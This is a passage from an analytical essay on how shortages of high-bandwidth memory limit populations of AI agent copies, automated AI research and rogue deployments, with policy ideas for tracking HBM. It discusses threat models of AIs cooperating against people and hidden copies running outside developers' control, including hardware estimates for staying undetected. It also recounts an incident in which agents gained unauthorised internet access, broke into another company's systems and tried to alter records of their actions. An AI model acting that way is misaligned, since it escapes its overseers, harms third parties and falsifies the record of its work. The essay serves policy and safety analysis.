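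Copies can also work faster than people and don't sleep. Three million copies each writing 35 tokens per second around the clock produce as many tokens as 38 million people thinking for eight hours a day. But if a person's daily work takes 8 million tokens, the highest of the earlier estimates, the copies do the work of only about 1.1 million people. The uncertainty about work per token is about as large as the effect of memory.

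The HBM shortage would also make it harder for such a population to buy or rent more hardware, which is how Karnofsky expects it to grow, because manufacturers have already sold their output and can't quickly make more. The AIs could outbid other customers for existing chips, but people would probably notice them buying enough to run hundreds of millions of copies. The shortage wouldn't stop the AIs from finding ways to run more copies on the same machines.

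The argument also assumes that AIs around the world, including those that people use to defend themselves, cooperate against people. In that case, the relevant number is the world total, which was about 120 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025. Otherwise, the threat comes from a smaller group, and some of the remaining copies may be working against that group.

### An automated research workforce

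A company can gain from AI researchers long before they outnumber people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's current hardware could match the work of 2 million to 200 million top human researchers, once models reach expert level at today's running costs. They define an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less.

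The central estimate of 20 million digital workers follows Epoch AI's method, dividing 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. Models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in attempts at AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Like Epoch AI's own estimate, the 20 million figure doesn't account for memory and may be too high for long contexts. But even a workforce a hundred times smaller would match 20,000 to 2 million people, while leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

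The effect of that reduction on the pace of research is less clear. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AIs do all the research, better software also provides more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

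Estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are highly uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 2.7 in one area. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

The initial number of researchers doesn't affect *r*, so in this model a memory limit can delay an intelligence explosion but can't determine whether one happens. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the average estimates of λ and β, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Their estimate of the workforce doesn't enter this calculation, because they start from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

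### Diminishing returns to parallel researchers

The model assumes that adding researchers speeds up progress no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues this is implausible. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

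AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from each other's results and avoid doing the same thing twice. AIs may find this easier than people because they can share code and records immediately. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have developed quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins.

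At any given time, only so many researchers can work productively in parallel. Trammell considers three ways this limit could change. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, the explosion comes later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies.

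Evidence from Anthropic suggests that speed matters more than the number of agents. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AI is already speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the result as models improving roughly twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

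Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much research labour a doubling would require:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing capacity for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold.
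3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. Cotra stresses that this is like one researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth much more than a team of ten.

The table shows how much slower algorithmic progress would be under each of these views with less research labour but the same computing capacity for experiments.

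| Assumption | A tenth of the labour | A hundredth of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.4, the average used by Chan and colleagues | 25 times slower | 630 times slower |
| Labour and experiments matter equally (Cotra) | 3 times slower | 10 times slower |
| More researchers than can work in parallel (Trammell) | no slower, if enough remain | no slower, if enough remain |

The first row is the least plausible for very large workforces. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, even though some would duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical estimates may be too high because computing capacity was growing rapidly at the same time.

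If faster copies are worth more than additional ones, a company will run fewer copies at higher speed. Memory bandwidth then matters more, because the chips must read each copy's cache more often. At the extreme, the company needs SRAM or much faster communication between chips, and it may end up with a small number of very fast copies.

### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

AI systems that do research also need chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, guesses that AI companies spend about 60% of their computing capacity on customers, 30% on training the next model and 10% on experiments. It argues that if AI researchers have no better ideas than the best people, "it makes sense to run zero copies", because experiments are already the bottleneck. It also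 quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who thought that ten times as much compute would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times as fast.

That conclusion depends on how much hardware each copy needs. At about 990 active copies per rack, 25,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of context need about 25 GB200 racks, or 0.25% of the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so running them would hardly affect experiments. With the large dense model in the *AI 2027* forecast, 25,000 copies that read as much as coding agents would use 6% of the company's capacity, and 100,000 would use about a quarter. The company would then have to give up a lot of experiments whenever it added copies.

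The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that running zero copies would already be a mistake, though the company's AIs mostly help people get more done.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether labour can replace computing capacity in AI research. In its main model it can do so easily, so a larger AI workforce could keep speeding up progress on the same hardware. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing capacity. If the second model is right, cutting the AI workforce a hundredfold might make little difference to progress, because the company couldn't run enough experiments to keep the larger workforce busy.

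Benjamin Jones finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. More copies can raise output on the automated tasks, but they don't remove the need for the other tasks.

### Copies outside their developer's machines

Some threat models involve copies of an AI model that run without the developer's knowledge or permission, either hidden in the developer's own systems or on hardware elsewhere. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such a deployment could consist of very few copies.

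Copies spread across many machines lose the savings of batching, because each machine needs its own set of weights and has to read them for only a few copies.

One GB200 rack can hold about 2,900 copies of Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of context each. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for the 500 GB of weights and 31 contexts. Running the same 2,900 copies in groups of 31 takes 94 servers, which have about 4.4 times the rack's computing capacity. Giving each copy its own server takes about 136 times the rack's capacity. A copy running alone writes faster, but with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass and speculative decoding, it can't exceed about 600 tokens per second, 17 times the usual 35. Using a separate server for each copy therefore still wastes at least seven eighths of the hardware.

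Copies running in groups of about 30 still keep much of the benefit of batching. At 30% of its listed bandwidth, the server can read its full memory 12 or 13 times per second, which gives each copy close to 38 tokens per second with speculative decoding.

Yuan and Long estimate that such a server costs $21 an hour, in line with rental prices. A million dollars a year would pay for about five servers, enough to run five copies alone or about 170 in groups. The paper gives a much higher limit for DeepSeek-R1, about 2,200 sequences of 32,000 tokens each on an eight-GPU server, but that looks about ten times too high. The model's 4-bit weights take up around 400 GB, which leaves 240 GB on an H100 server, enough for only about 210 such sequences with an 8-bit compressed cache.

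Karnofsky suggests that a modest amount of property safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AIs, but gives no hardware estimate. A million copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts would need between 350 and 1,000 GB200 racks, or roughly 1 to 2% of all the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025. That many racks would be hard to hide. A few hundred copies would need at most a fraction of one rack, so counting racks wouldn't reveal them.

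A dispersed population of agents one-tenth the size could do less work at once, but it would be just as able to persist. A memory limit protects most against large-scale operations and very little against a small group that tries to avoid attention.

### How fast a lone copy runs

Even cheap chips can be fast enough for small models. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Josef Chen (2026) measured how quickly three models with 7 to 8 billion weights generate text for a single user on four NVIDIA chips. The weights were in 16-bit format, and contexts ranged from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For each combination, Chen compared the time per token with the minimum time needed to read the weights and the cache at the chip's listed bandwidth.

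The L4 is a small data-centre chip with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Running Qwen-2.5-7B with a 2,048-token context, it reached 81% of its listed bandwidth, while an H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but generated text only about four times as fast. Longer contexts made both chips less efficient. With Mistral-7B and a 16,384-token context, the L4 fell to 35% and the H100 to 19%.

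Chen attributes the difference to the time the server's processor needs to start each of the many small operations on the GPU. On a slow chip, the memory reads take long enough to cover this delay, but on a fast chip they finish sooner and the GPU has to wait. To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence of operations once and had the GPU replay it. This made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster.

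The test supports the explanation, but the explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Even after the change, the H100 reached only about a third of its listed bandwidth, so other delays must still take up most of the time.

With the best software settings for each chip, the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token and the H100 took 11.8. The comparison favours the L4, which used 4-bit weights while the H100 used 16-bit ones. Even so, for a single copy of a small model, better software can increase speed as much as a much more expensive chip can.

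The results don't extend directly to large models. The L4 has only 24 GB of memory, and the weights of Kimi K2.6 would fill more than 20 of these chips, which would have to exchange data for every token. A commenter on *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a set of scenarios about a future model, expects methods for speeding up a copy to be harder to use on hardware the user doesn't control, because these methods may need special connections between chips. The commenter estimates that running copies four times faster would cut their number eightfold, which would be a serious loss for a small, dispersed population.

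### A few very fast or very capable copies

A shortage of memory would hardly affect harmful operations that require only as much labour as a small organisation can provide. *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems* cites past operations by the most capable hacking groups, which typically took tens to hundreds of skilled people months or years, and estimates that a major attack needs at least 10,000 hours of human labour. If an hour of work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, a hundred copies of a model running at 35 tokens per second each could produce the equivalent of those 10,000 hours in three days to a month. The copies would also need the right skills, and some steps would take longer because they depend on events outside the computer.

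An incident in 2026 also involved fairly few copies. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated with each other and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their own actions. One or two GB200 racks could run that many copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts.

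Ability can matter more than speed. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If a single copy could find a decisive scientific result or persuade a key official, running a hundredth as many copies would change the threat very little. The model's weights would still have to fit in memory, but even the 10 trillion 4-bit weights assumed in *AI 2027* would take only 5 TB, less than half the memory of a GB200 rack.

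### Whether scarcity gives time and control

A memory shortage could give governments and companies more time to prepare, since new factories take years to build. At the growth rates above, each tenfold reduction in the agent population equals a delay of eight months to two years. Because every large AI chip needs HBM, the shortage also slows the growth of training and experiments.

That time would help most against threats that depend on large numbers of agents. It may help much less with the research workforce, because leading companies already have enough memory for tens of thousands of copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. The shortage also limits defensive uses of AI. Chan and colleagues expect that cyberattacks and defences could advance at similar speeds, since AI can work on both. But if memory is scarce, organisations with less money may have too few copies to check their own systems.

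HBM is also a possible point of control, because it has only three main suppliers and is already subject to export controls. Governments could make large purchases conditional on safety measures, or require companies to report where they install the chips. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads.

Control over HBM wouldn't reach the roughly 2 million TB already in AI chips at the end of 2025 unless governments also monitored existing data centres. Small models can run on chips without HBM, as Chen's measurements on the L4 show, and Skymizer's cards for large models don't need it either. Running millions of copies on those cards would be very expensive, but they could run a few. Control over HBM could therefore limit large populations of agents much more effectively than small ones.

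### Concentration and sudden growth

Scarcity also favours buyers who can pay the most and sign contracts years ahead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s from its competitor xAI. By May of that year, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30%.

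This concentration matters for threats that involve people as well as AIs. Chan and colleagues warn that checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. Having a hundred times fewer AI copies could make this problem worse if nearly all of them worked for one or two owners. But a few large companies are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones.

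Scarcity could also end suddenly if someone designed a model that needs much less memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already needs only about one-fortieth as much cache per token as Kimi K2.6. The number of working copies wouldn't rise 40-fold, though, because arithmetic would become the limit.

If a new design made long contexts take no more resources to process than short ones, a GB200 rack could support roughly 7,600 copies working as coding agents, almost eight times the 990 that bandwidth allows on long contexts without speculative decoding. A provider that already uses speculative decoding would gain about three- to fivefold. This rough calculation starts from Epoch AI's calibrated estimate for short requests, in which a rack supports 11,400 copies that process nine tokens, input and output combined, for every token they write. Coding agents process about 13.5, so the number of copies falls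 by a third.

An eightfold rise on existing hardware equals about 20 months of growth at 3.4-fold a year. It would probably take some time, because a new attention design usually requires training a new model, and Chan and colleagues say that frontier training runs can take three months or more. But outsiders might not learn of the change until the company deployed the model. The leading companies don't publish their cache sizes, so they may have made this change already, in which case today's capacity includes some of the rise.

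Larger jumps would require models that also do much less arithmetic per token. Chan and colleagues expect even the current pace of efficiency improvements to make a fully automated research workforce 100 times larger over months or years. A policy that relies on scarcity therefore needs to account for software improvements as well as new factories.

The case for using memory scarcity to gain time is stronger than the case for relying on it as a permanent limit. The argument about concentration is strongest for automated research, where one company can run enough AI agents to speed up its work even if the world has far too few to match the human workforce.

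### What governments and researchers could track

HBM shipments would give an early indication of how many large AI systems companies can build. A useful record of shipments would include the capacity and bandwidth of the stacks, the chips they go into and the companies that install them. Contracts and factory construction would show likely changes in shipments several years ahead. Li and Bye's estimate of the agent population already uses expected HBM shipments.

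The usual measure of computing capacity leaves out memory size and bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts chips by their listed 8-bit arithmetic speed relative to an H100. GB200 and GB300 racks have about the same 8-bit speed, but GB300 racks have 54% more memory. Recording memory size and bandwidth alongside arithmetic speed would show which systems can hold many long contexts.

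Hardware records can't show how efficiently companies use the memory. For that, auditors would need some figures from inside the companies:

- the cache size per token of their main models, and the typical context length of their agents;
- the number of active and paused copies, and the speed at which the active ones write;
- the share of computing capacity that goes to customers, experiments, training and AI researchers.

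Chan and colleagues recommend reporting how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because this would help estimate the returns to additional researchers. These figures could be commercially sensitive, so companies might share them confidentially with auditors or governments.

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many copies a company can use productively. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number is rising.
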